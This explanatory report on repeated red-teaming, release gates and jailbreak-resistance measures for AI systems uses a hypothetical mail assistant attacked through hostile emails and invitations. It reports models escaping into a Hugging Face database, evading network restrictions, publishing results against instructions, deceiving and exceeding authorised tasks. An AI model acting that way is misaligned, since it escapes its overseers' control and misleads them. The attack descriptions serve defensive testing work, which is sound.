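The new model alone adds one percentage point and the calendar alone adds half a point. If the two effects added up, Release B would obey about 3.5% of the emails, but it obeys 9%. Perhaps the new model is more likely to use whatever tools it has. A team that tested each change separately would have approved both.

In its guidance on planning red teaming, Microsoft similarly advises testing both the base model and the finished application, before and after mitigations are in place. A team short of time could test the complete Release B first and run the other configurations only if the result is worse than Release A's.

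### Reruns when the product hasn't changed

Some reruns should be scheduled at regular intervals, because attackers learn and documents change even when the product doesn't. In its guidance on recurring validation, Microsoft suggests starting with tests every quarter for high-risk agents and every six months for lower-risk ones, with extra scans after a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Agents that change often should be tested more frequently. The mail assistant reads text from strangers and can act on it, so it belongs in the quarterly group.

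How long a weakness goes unnoticed depends on the interval between tests and on how good they are. Let T be the interval and d the chance that one test finds a given weakness. If the weakness appears at a random moment, then

average time undetected = T × (1/d − 1/2)

A weakness stays open for an average of half an interval before the next test, plus a full interval for each test that misses it. If each test has probability d of finding the weakness, the average number of misses is 1/d − 1. A quarterly test that finds the weakness half the time leaves it open for about 137 days on average, and the same test every six months leaves it open for about 273 days. A daily automated test that finds it only 10% of the time would leave it open for less than ten days on average.

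The formula makes weak daily tests look better than they are because it assumes that each run has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable for an attack that works only on some runs, but a stored suite that doesn't contain the right attack will miss the weakness however often it runs. Microsoft therefore asks for both the original attack scenarios and any developed since the last scan.

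If an agent fails new scenarios after a model update, the company should run the new attacks on both the old and new versions to see whether the update caused the failure. Microsoft also calls this a security regression if the agent passed every scenario at deployment, but the old version never faced the new scenarios and might have failed them too. If only the new version fails, the company can go back to the old model while it makes a repair. If both fail, its employees have been exposed since Release A.

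Some events shouldn't wait for the next scheduled test. If an employee reports that someone cancelled a meeting in her name, the team should take the report through the same steps as a tester's finding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk, sets out a similar process for incidents, in which the company finds the root cause, scope and impact and then works on longer-term solutions. The mail assistant's team should also ask why its last assessment missed the problem. If the testers never tried attacks through invitations, the threat list needs revising. If they tried only weak ones, their other results may also be too optimistic.

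When researchers publish a new attack and the product meets its preconditions, the team should try the attack on the product within days, because attackers can read the same publication.

If a provider announces that it will retire the model the company uses, the company should test the replacement while the old version is still available. It can then compare the two and keep using the old version for as long as it is available if the replacement fails. If the stored requests suggest that the provider has changed the model without notice, the company should treat it as a new model until it has evidence otherwise.

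### Why internal use can count as deployment

A rule that requires testing "before deployment" is weak if a company can use the product for months and call it a trial. Suppose the company wants 30 employees to try Release B before the assessment is finished. Their inboxes receive mail from strangers, and the assistant can change their real calendars. The trial exposes fewer people than a full rollout, but an attacker can reach them in the same way. The company should make the release decision before the trial, or run the trial on test accounts with invented data.

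Developers of the most capable models have another reason for caution, because a model may cause harm without an attacker. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal test in July 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to an aeroplane on a test flight crashing onto people who were not on board. Employees may also have access to versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and a model that helps write the code for its successors could sabotage the research.

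OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks. Once a model reaches the "High" level of cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) for large-scale internal deployment. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move.

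Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on this review. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that such reports must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic therefore makes this judgement itself, although it has the strongest interest in using the model.

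### A release gate for the mail assistant

The company should set its release criteria before testing starts, because people with a launch date to meet will find reasons to accept a bad result, and they may believe those reasons. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* recommends a policy requiring every new agent to pass a red-team scan before it goes into production, because otherwise only some teams will test.

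Part of the gate for Release B might look like this. The last column gives results for the new model with the calendar switched off.

| Test | Threshold | Release B | Calendar off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, 300 runs | No unsafe run | None | None |
| Forged calls to outside recipients or guests | All blocked | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 |
| New hostile emails, 400 | 95% upper bound below 5% | 9% obeyed; bound about 12% | 3% obeyed; bound 4.8% |
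| New hostile invitations, 400 | 95% upper bound below 5% | 11% obeyed; bound about 14% | Does not apply |
| Ordinary tasks wrongly refused | At most 5 of 100 | 4 | 3 |

The threshold for new attacks applies to the upper bound on their success rate, so a team can't pass by testing too little. If a team tested only 20 hostile emails and none succeeded, the release would pass on the observed rate of 0% but fail on the upper bound of 14%.

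The rule against outside recipients and guests blocked every forged call, but how often the assistant tries to obey still matters because calendar actions can also do harm inside the company. An instruction to cancel tomorrow's board meeting has no outside recipient, so the rule would not block it.

One named person should decide whether to release the system. This could be the head of security, but preferably not the manager whose targets depend on the launch date. Microsoft's guidance on AI security controls recommends recording approvals and deployment authorisations, and keeping developers separate from security reviewers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. This makes responsibility clear, but the leaders who can reject the advice also answer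 for the company's commercial results.

Release B fails, so the head of security must restrict, delay or cancel it. She could restrict it by releasing the new model with the calendar off. Any restricted version needs its own test results, and the testers already have them for this one from the four-way comparison. If the product manager instead proposed a calendar that accepts invitations only from colleagues, the testers would have to attack that version before anyone approved it.

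Delaying keeps Release A in service while the engineers repair the calendar. It can also leave security weaknesses unfixed if the new release contains repairs that the old one lacks, in which case the company should try to ship those repairs separately. Cancelling makes sense if several repairs have failed and the calendar isn't worth the remaining risk.

OpenAI chose to restrict access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released it in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers and plans to extend access to other approved security customers. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the release presupposes that OpenAI had specified them. Vetting reduces the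 number of people who might misuse the model, but someone using a stolen customer account would bypass it.

**Exceptions need an end date.** Suppose that in the version with the calendar off, the testers have finished only 50 of 400 planned attacks through shared documents, and none succeeded. The upper bound is 5.8%, slightly over the limit. The head of security might accept this risk for three weeks while the testers finish. The record should state which threshold the release missed and by how much, why she accepted the risk, and what limits the harm until then. The exception should end on a fixed date, or sooner if the model, prompt or tools change. If it expires before the testers finish, document search should be switched off until someone makes a new decision, because otherwise nobody has a reason to reopen the question.

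Similarly, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's justification for accepting a model's remaining risks includes foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

### Cost, deadlines and the case for lighter tests

Stricter testing can be expensive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the security requirements that OpenAI introduced in its research environments after the Hugging Face incident caused significant costs and delays. Where OpenAI monitors the models' activity, running them takes an estimated 20% more computing power.

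A tight schedule can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once required evaluations of dangerous capabilities every three months. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that the extra time had made them better (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

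The formula for undetected weaknesses suggests that a test run every six months would have to find a weakness about 67% of the time to leave it open no longer, on average, than a quarterly test that finds it 40% of the time. That is a large improvement to expect from extending a deadline. The comparison with security testing is rough because Anthropic was measuring model capabilities, which often grow gradually from one model to the next, while a security flaw may appear suddenly.

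Lighter tests are reasonable after small changes. If every prompt edit required a full assessment, engineers would save up their edits and release twenty at once, and nobody could tell which one had caused a failure. Some would stop reporting small edits. With a quick test for each edit, the team can trace a failure to the line that changed and revert that line the same day.

But small losses can add up undetected. Suppose ten prompt edits each raise the success rate of hostile emails by 0.3 percentage points, from 2% to 5% in total. By the formula for comparing two releases, detecting the first increase would take about 36,600 attempts on each version, while detecting the whole rise would take about 585. The company should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than the previous one. It should also limit how many light tests it runs in a row.

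According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's code normally requires developers to bring in independent evaluators, but a developer may claim an exemption if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark performance, which is weak evidence of security because two models with the same scores can be vulnerable to different attacks.

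Automation may make full assessments cheap enough that fewer changes need an exemption. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with bug bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covered only one kind of safeguard. An automated system that attacks classifiers wouldn't necessarily find a leak through a calendar invitation.

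If testing finishes the day before a launch, the company can only ship or cancel. Finishing the first full round of attacks halfway through the schedule leaves time to repair the failures and attack again.

### What laws and company policies require

Most formal rules on when to rerun an assessment are for developers of the most powerful models, and some are promises that a company can rewrite. The EU AI Act is law, but the safety and security chapter of its code of practice (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) binds only the developers that sign it.

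According to CSET, the chapter requires signatories to carry out the full risk-management process before major deployment decisions, including releasing a new model with systemic risk (a risk of very large-scale harm) or significantly updating an existing one. BCLP, a law firm, adds that they must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, and repeat the risk assessment under their framework at least every 12 months. It matters a lot which updates count as significant, because a safeguard can weaken in an update that its developer considers minor.

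California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is also law. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the documentation requirements of that act and the EU code, and its *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, which may go further. Anthropic similarly uses separate documents for legal duties that differ from or exceed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a report. Version 3.3, from May, refined the rules for updates between reports.

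In 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European standards body ETSI based a technical standard on it. Under the code, developers should treat a major system update as a new version and test its security again. Of the texts covered here, the code best fits the mail assistant because it applies to ordinary AI systems as well as the most powerful models.

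| Text | Status | When to assess |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet duties under the EU AI Act | Before a release or significant update; at least every 12 months |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Company policy | Before covered deployments; safeguards during development at the Critical level |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 | Company policy | Risk Report every three to six months, with updates in between |
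| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | After every major update, as for a new version |

A company can loosen its own policy when the policy puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

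In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. He argues elsewhere that the change broke promises people had relied on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related point, arguing that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The mail assistant's gate would have a similar gap if it required the assistant to resist hostile email without setting the 5% limit.

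Some flexibility is useful, because a rule written for last year's models may require the wrong tests. Anthropic has also clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require a pause, but customers can't plan around an optional pause. A yearly legal minimum is slow compared with the pace of releases, but a developer can't waive it in response to a rival's release.

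Both policies may change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In October Anthropic announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes this framework as separate from safeguards for individual models.

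### Three decisions in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn from internal use an unreleased model built for long tasks. Transformer reports that the model had, among other things, published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private. OpenAI later restored access with additional monitoring. In terms of the gate, OpenAI delayed the model and then gave it a restricted internal release, but only after it was already in use. A review before internal deployment would have been the better time to find the problem, provided its tests were long enough for the behaviour to appear.

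Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted and then resumed external cyber evaluations of its models. Red teams often give a model tools and remove safeguards to see what it can do, so a badly isolated test can harm outsiders even if the product never ships. The mail assistant's testers face a small version of this risk and should make sure their hostile emails can't reach real customers or suppliers.

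In the third decision, announced on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further training. In its November post, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

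This is the best public evidence that a developer's tests can stop a commercially important release. It doesn't show that OpenAI has a gate of the kind described above. Jain's remark implies a standard, but OpenAI hasn't published the threshold or the model's score, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set the standard beforehand or how far short of it the model fell.

OpenAI has been more specific about how it restarts work. After the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed research workloads one at a time before letting them resume, and many were still on hold in mid-August. When a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35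 seconds of an order.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these decisions. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work concerns models during training and internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

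## Whether repeated testing makes systems harder to attack

A company can run several rounds of attack and repair before each release and still ship a product that is as easy to attack as the previous one. To find out whether the testing helps, it has to measure how well each release resists attack. Comparing releases is difficult because the testers and their tools change along with the product.

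### What would count as improvement

The mail assistant could become more secure from one release to the next in at least four ways.

| Measure | What the company compares | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success at equal effort | Share of new hostile emails that work when testers spend the same number of days on each release | Testers learn, so the later release faces better attackers |
| Expert time per success | Hours before a skilled tester first gets company data out | The time depends on which attacks the tester already knows |
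| Harm per success | What the attacker gets: one invitation, or a year of correspondence | An average can hide one very harmful case |
| Repair time | Days from a report to a repair that passes a retest | A quick patch may block only the reported wording |

These measures can move in different directions. If the company stops the assistant from sending email outside the company, hostile emails will fool the model as often as before, but each successful attack will do less harm. A filter that blocks every published attack delays the first successful attack, but the new attack that eventually gets through may work every time.

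The number of weaknesses testers find doesn't by itself show whether a system has become harder to attack. Suppose testers found 17 weaknesses in one release of an AI assistant and 8 in the next. The assistant may have improved, or the testers may have had half as many days, or their best attacker may have left. The count can also rise because the company hired a more skilled tester. Even if the testing effort stayed constant, the count wouldn't show how much harm the weaknesses could do or whether anyone fixed them.

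### The fortyfold rise in attack time

The best-known evidence of improvement is the time an expert needs to break a system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer requests for help with biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the older system, because a publicly known attack worked, and over seven hours on the newer one, where the expert had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

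The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is 42-fold, which AISI rounds to 40-fold. Other measures show less progress. The two attacks worked about equally well once the expert had them. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and says the information they extract is nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. For these two systems, though, AISI compared only how often they complied, which doesn't show whether a novice could have used the answers.

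The 10 minutes also leave out the time someone else spent inventing the public attack. If the seven-hour attack became public and the developer didn't block it, the next attacker would need only minutes too. So the comparison partly measures how well each system was protected against known attacks. Repeated testing should help with that, but so could a single round of testing, just before release, that tried every attack published on the internet.

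AISI gives a single time for each system, and search times depend partly on luck. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching. Then, for two equally well-defended systems,

chance that the later search takes at least r times as long as the earlier one = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

A 42-fold rise would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A tenfold rise would occur by chance 9% of the time, so smaller differences between single searches are much less convincing.

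In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at AISI, Davies (2025) gives several other attack times, which he calls "a pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

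Gaps in safeguards are large enough to change the answer to whether AI systems are becoming harder to attack. Some safeguards, such as a separate model that monitors conversations for biological misuse, cover only one subject. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. When a model's weights are open, users can remove its refusals and switch off any monitor, and the developer can't patch copies on other people's computers, so repeated testing after release can improve only the next model.

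### What may have caused the rise

AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Only the last of these is repeated testing. Because these changes were introduced together, comparing two systems can't show how much each contributed, or whether a developer that spent the same money on monitoring alone would have done as well.

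AISI also doesn't name the two systems or say whether one company made both. If different companies made them, some of the 40-fold rise may come from differences between providers, which Davies found could be tenfold even among models of about the same age.

There is better evidence against one rival explanation, that models resist attacks simply because they have become more intelligent. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it understands an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. Davies concludes that the gains come mainly from companies' investment, which is plausible, but that investment covers both building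 defences and testing them.

The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with several steps. Six hours is close to the seven that the biological jailbreak took, but this result doesn't extend the biological comparison because it concerns cyber requests, and there is no earlier cyber time to compare it with. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so the case gives no usable repair time either.

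### Successive models on the same test

A comparison is more informative if one tester runs the same test on two versions of a product. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); its post *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card; and *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

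| Newer model | Test | Previous version | Newer model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Planted instructions resisted | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber jailbreak requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | Universal jailbreaks for biology, expert-guided | 10 | 0 |

The increase from 96.23% to 99.79% means the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of success against the previous version and about 330 against Astra.

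The gain may be smaller against unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI measured it with automated attacks from GPT-Red, the trained attacker it also uses to harden its models, so some of Astra's advantage could come from earlier exposure to GPT-Red's attacks. Testing with outside attackers is a better check, and OpenAI also had the model tested with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated red-teaming tools.

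Collections of stored jailbreaks have a different bias. For one fixed set, OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly, as OpenAI says of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the Gemma models, a new version may resist these prompts and still be just as vulnerable to others. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This tests whether the training generalises, but the prompts still target the older models. The rise in cyber refusals from 59% to 91.5% could also be inflated if OpenAI chose the prompts for that test in a similar way.

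An attacker that adapts to each model avoids this bias. In another test, OpenAI's automated attackers held conversations over several turns and changed their approach in response to the answers. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt the attacker's budget allowed. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. This result is OpenAI's best evidence that the model itself improved, because the company ran the jailbreak tests without the filters that protect the finished product.

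The tests don't last long enough to follow such results over many releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company replaced its older jailbreak benchmark with a harder one before GPT-5.4. OpenAI still tested GPT-5.5 on known prompt injections through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but it had dropped this test by the time of Astra because recent models nearly always passed. It introduced the GPT-Red injection tests with GPT-5.6, so that series has only two data points. In the part where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, the score has already reached 99.99%, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

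Readers therefore can't treat robustness scores from different system cards as a single trend. OpenAI also warns against this, because its graders and data change and its figures for an older model may come from an updated version of that model. A developer could keep a longer comparable record by running both the old and new tests on the same model whenever it changes tests.

FAR.AI's external comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 shows that progress can be uneven. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts had helped to design. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject. The expert-guided attacks that had worked for biology all failed on Grok 4.5, but the number that worked for chemistry, explosives, cyber, and radiological and nuclear threats was similar or higher. Random search found more universal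 jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. The same test found none in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so it can't show whether those models improved.

### What a controlled comparison would need

Even a perfect series of test results for one product would leave the cause of any improvement uncertain. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and for Astra it added new training techniques. It also reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and started a new wave of red teaming. Astra's results reflect all of this work.

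An experiment could isolate the effect of repetition. A developer would start with several copies of the same system and give each the same budget for testing and repair. For half of the copies, testers would attack for 20 days, then give the engineers all their findings at once. For the others, they would attack for five days, wait for the repairs and repeat this three more times. A new team that didn't know how each copy had been tested would then attack them all for equal lengths of time and check how many ordinary tasks each could still do.

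AISI's report, OpenAI's system cards and FAR.AI's leaderboard don't make this comparison, and Microsoft's account of Phi-3 has no single-run results to compare with. The experiment would also have to include enough copies in each group to average out luck, since one tester's good luck could decide the result if each group had only one copy.

The retest of the mail assistant's first repair gives good reason to expect that repeated testing helps. But that result doesn't show how much four rounds add over one, or when the company would do better to spend the money on removing a permission.

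### Raising the attacker's costs

Repeated testing doesn't have to eliminate every weakness to be worthwhile. If each round removes the easiest attacks, attackers have to spend more on the ones that remain, and some will give up. For independent attempts with the same chance of success,

average cost of one success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a hostile email costs an attacker $2 of his time to write, and a stolen document is worth $500 to him. If 2% of the emails succeed, each document costs him $100 on average, so the attack is profitable. If repairs make the assistant ten times harder to attack, cutting the success rate to 0.2%, the average cost rises to $1,000 and he would do better to stop. If a language model then writes the emails for two cents each, a hundredth of the original cost, the average falls to $10 per document and the attack is profitable again.

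FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by automated random search costs an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

This is strong evidence that some companies have made simple attacks much more expensive than others have. But the $14,000 is a lower bound, and it would have been higher for the same models if FAR.AI had tried more attacks and all of them had failed. The estimates also exclude methods that revise an attack based on the model's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

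An attacker's skill also affects how much effort an attack takes. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 1.8% and 46%, so the effort of random search is not a good guide to the effort an expert needs. The experts' gains were mostly in subjects where random search had already succeeded, which means a developer can use cheap automated tests to locate its weak areas.

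In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attack that once took an expert a day may soon need mainly computing time. Defenders can use the same tools, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, so automation favours whichever side can find and use a new weakness before the other responds. This makes repair time more important. Davies says his own team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and he thinks the field is a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

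The argument that repeated testing deters attackers by making jailbreaks harder to find has two further weaknesses. Once one attacker finds a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Attackers can also choose another target. Someone who wants general help with a weapon can use the least protected capable model, so making one product harder to jailbreak may only send them to another. A thief who wants a particular company's salary file has fewer options, but could still telephone an employee instead of attacking the company's AI assistant.

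AISI gives a more modest argument for making attacks harder. It expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to reproduce, so that eventually someone will offer them without good safeguards. Strong defences on today's leading systems can delay that point and give governments and other defenders time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be useful even if everyone expects attackers to defeat it in the end. The delay lasts only until a system with similar capabilities but weak safeguards becomes available.

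### Why teams may not repeat their tests

These arguments assume that testers return to old weaknesses and that companies act on the results. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) examined how this works in practice. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals, then labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

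Researchers found that organisations often encouraged red teamers, openly or implicitly, to invent something new instead of thoroughly testing known weaknesses. One interviewee, an outside expert on a government project, recalled a manager telling the team to use its imagination. The manager assumed that engineers had already defended against any attack documented online. Defenders who see a list of planned attacks can also prepare for them, which makes those attacks less rewarding for the red team.

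New attacks are necessary, but the manager's assumption also needed to be checked with regression tests. A company that never reruns old attacks also cannot compare two versions, because each version is tested against a different set of attacks. OpenAI's approach for Astra, which combined old jailbreaks with new red teaming, is better.

When testing starts late, fixing a serious flaw can require expensive changes. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before release. One tester said that his boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and found a flaw in the architecture that the defenders could not repair. The team's leaders ordered it to stop attacking. Ren and colleagues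 recommend starting red teaming earlier, while the design is still easy to change.

Some organisations tested only what regulators required, such as whether a model would reproduce words from an official list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in the industry.

The study helps explain how repeated testing can fail, but it can't show how often it does. The sample is small and comes from one country, more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and the evidence for a preference for novelty comes largely from one person. People with frustrating experiences may also have been more willing to talk. Still, the pressures the interviewees describe, such as launch dates and the cost of late changes, exist in most companies that build software.

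### Testing without follow-up

These accounts give some support to the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teaming without follow-up is a performance. Majumdar and colleagues don't expect a company to fix everything, so a test can still serve its purpose if the head of security formally accepts a minor risk. Their criticism applies when testers report a finding and nobody has to decide what to do about it.

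A company's testing can also be for show without the company intending it. Ren and colleagues draw on organisational research that distinguishes between adopting a policy without carrying it out and carrying it out faithfully without achieving its purpose. A company that announces quarterly red teaming and skips two quarters has the first problem, which an auditor can find by checking the calendar. If it tests every quarter but always uses the same 40 emails, the assistant may be no harder to attack, and the calendar won't reveal that.

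Majumdar and colleagues argue for how testing should work but don't measure how many companies fall short. Outsiders could judge a company more easily if it published what happened to its findings. Suppose two companies each report 17 weaknesses. The first says it repaired 15 and retested them with new attacks after a median of six days, and it names the person who accepted the other two. The second gives only the total. Either company could publish these details without revealing how the attacks worked.
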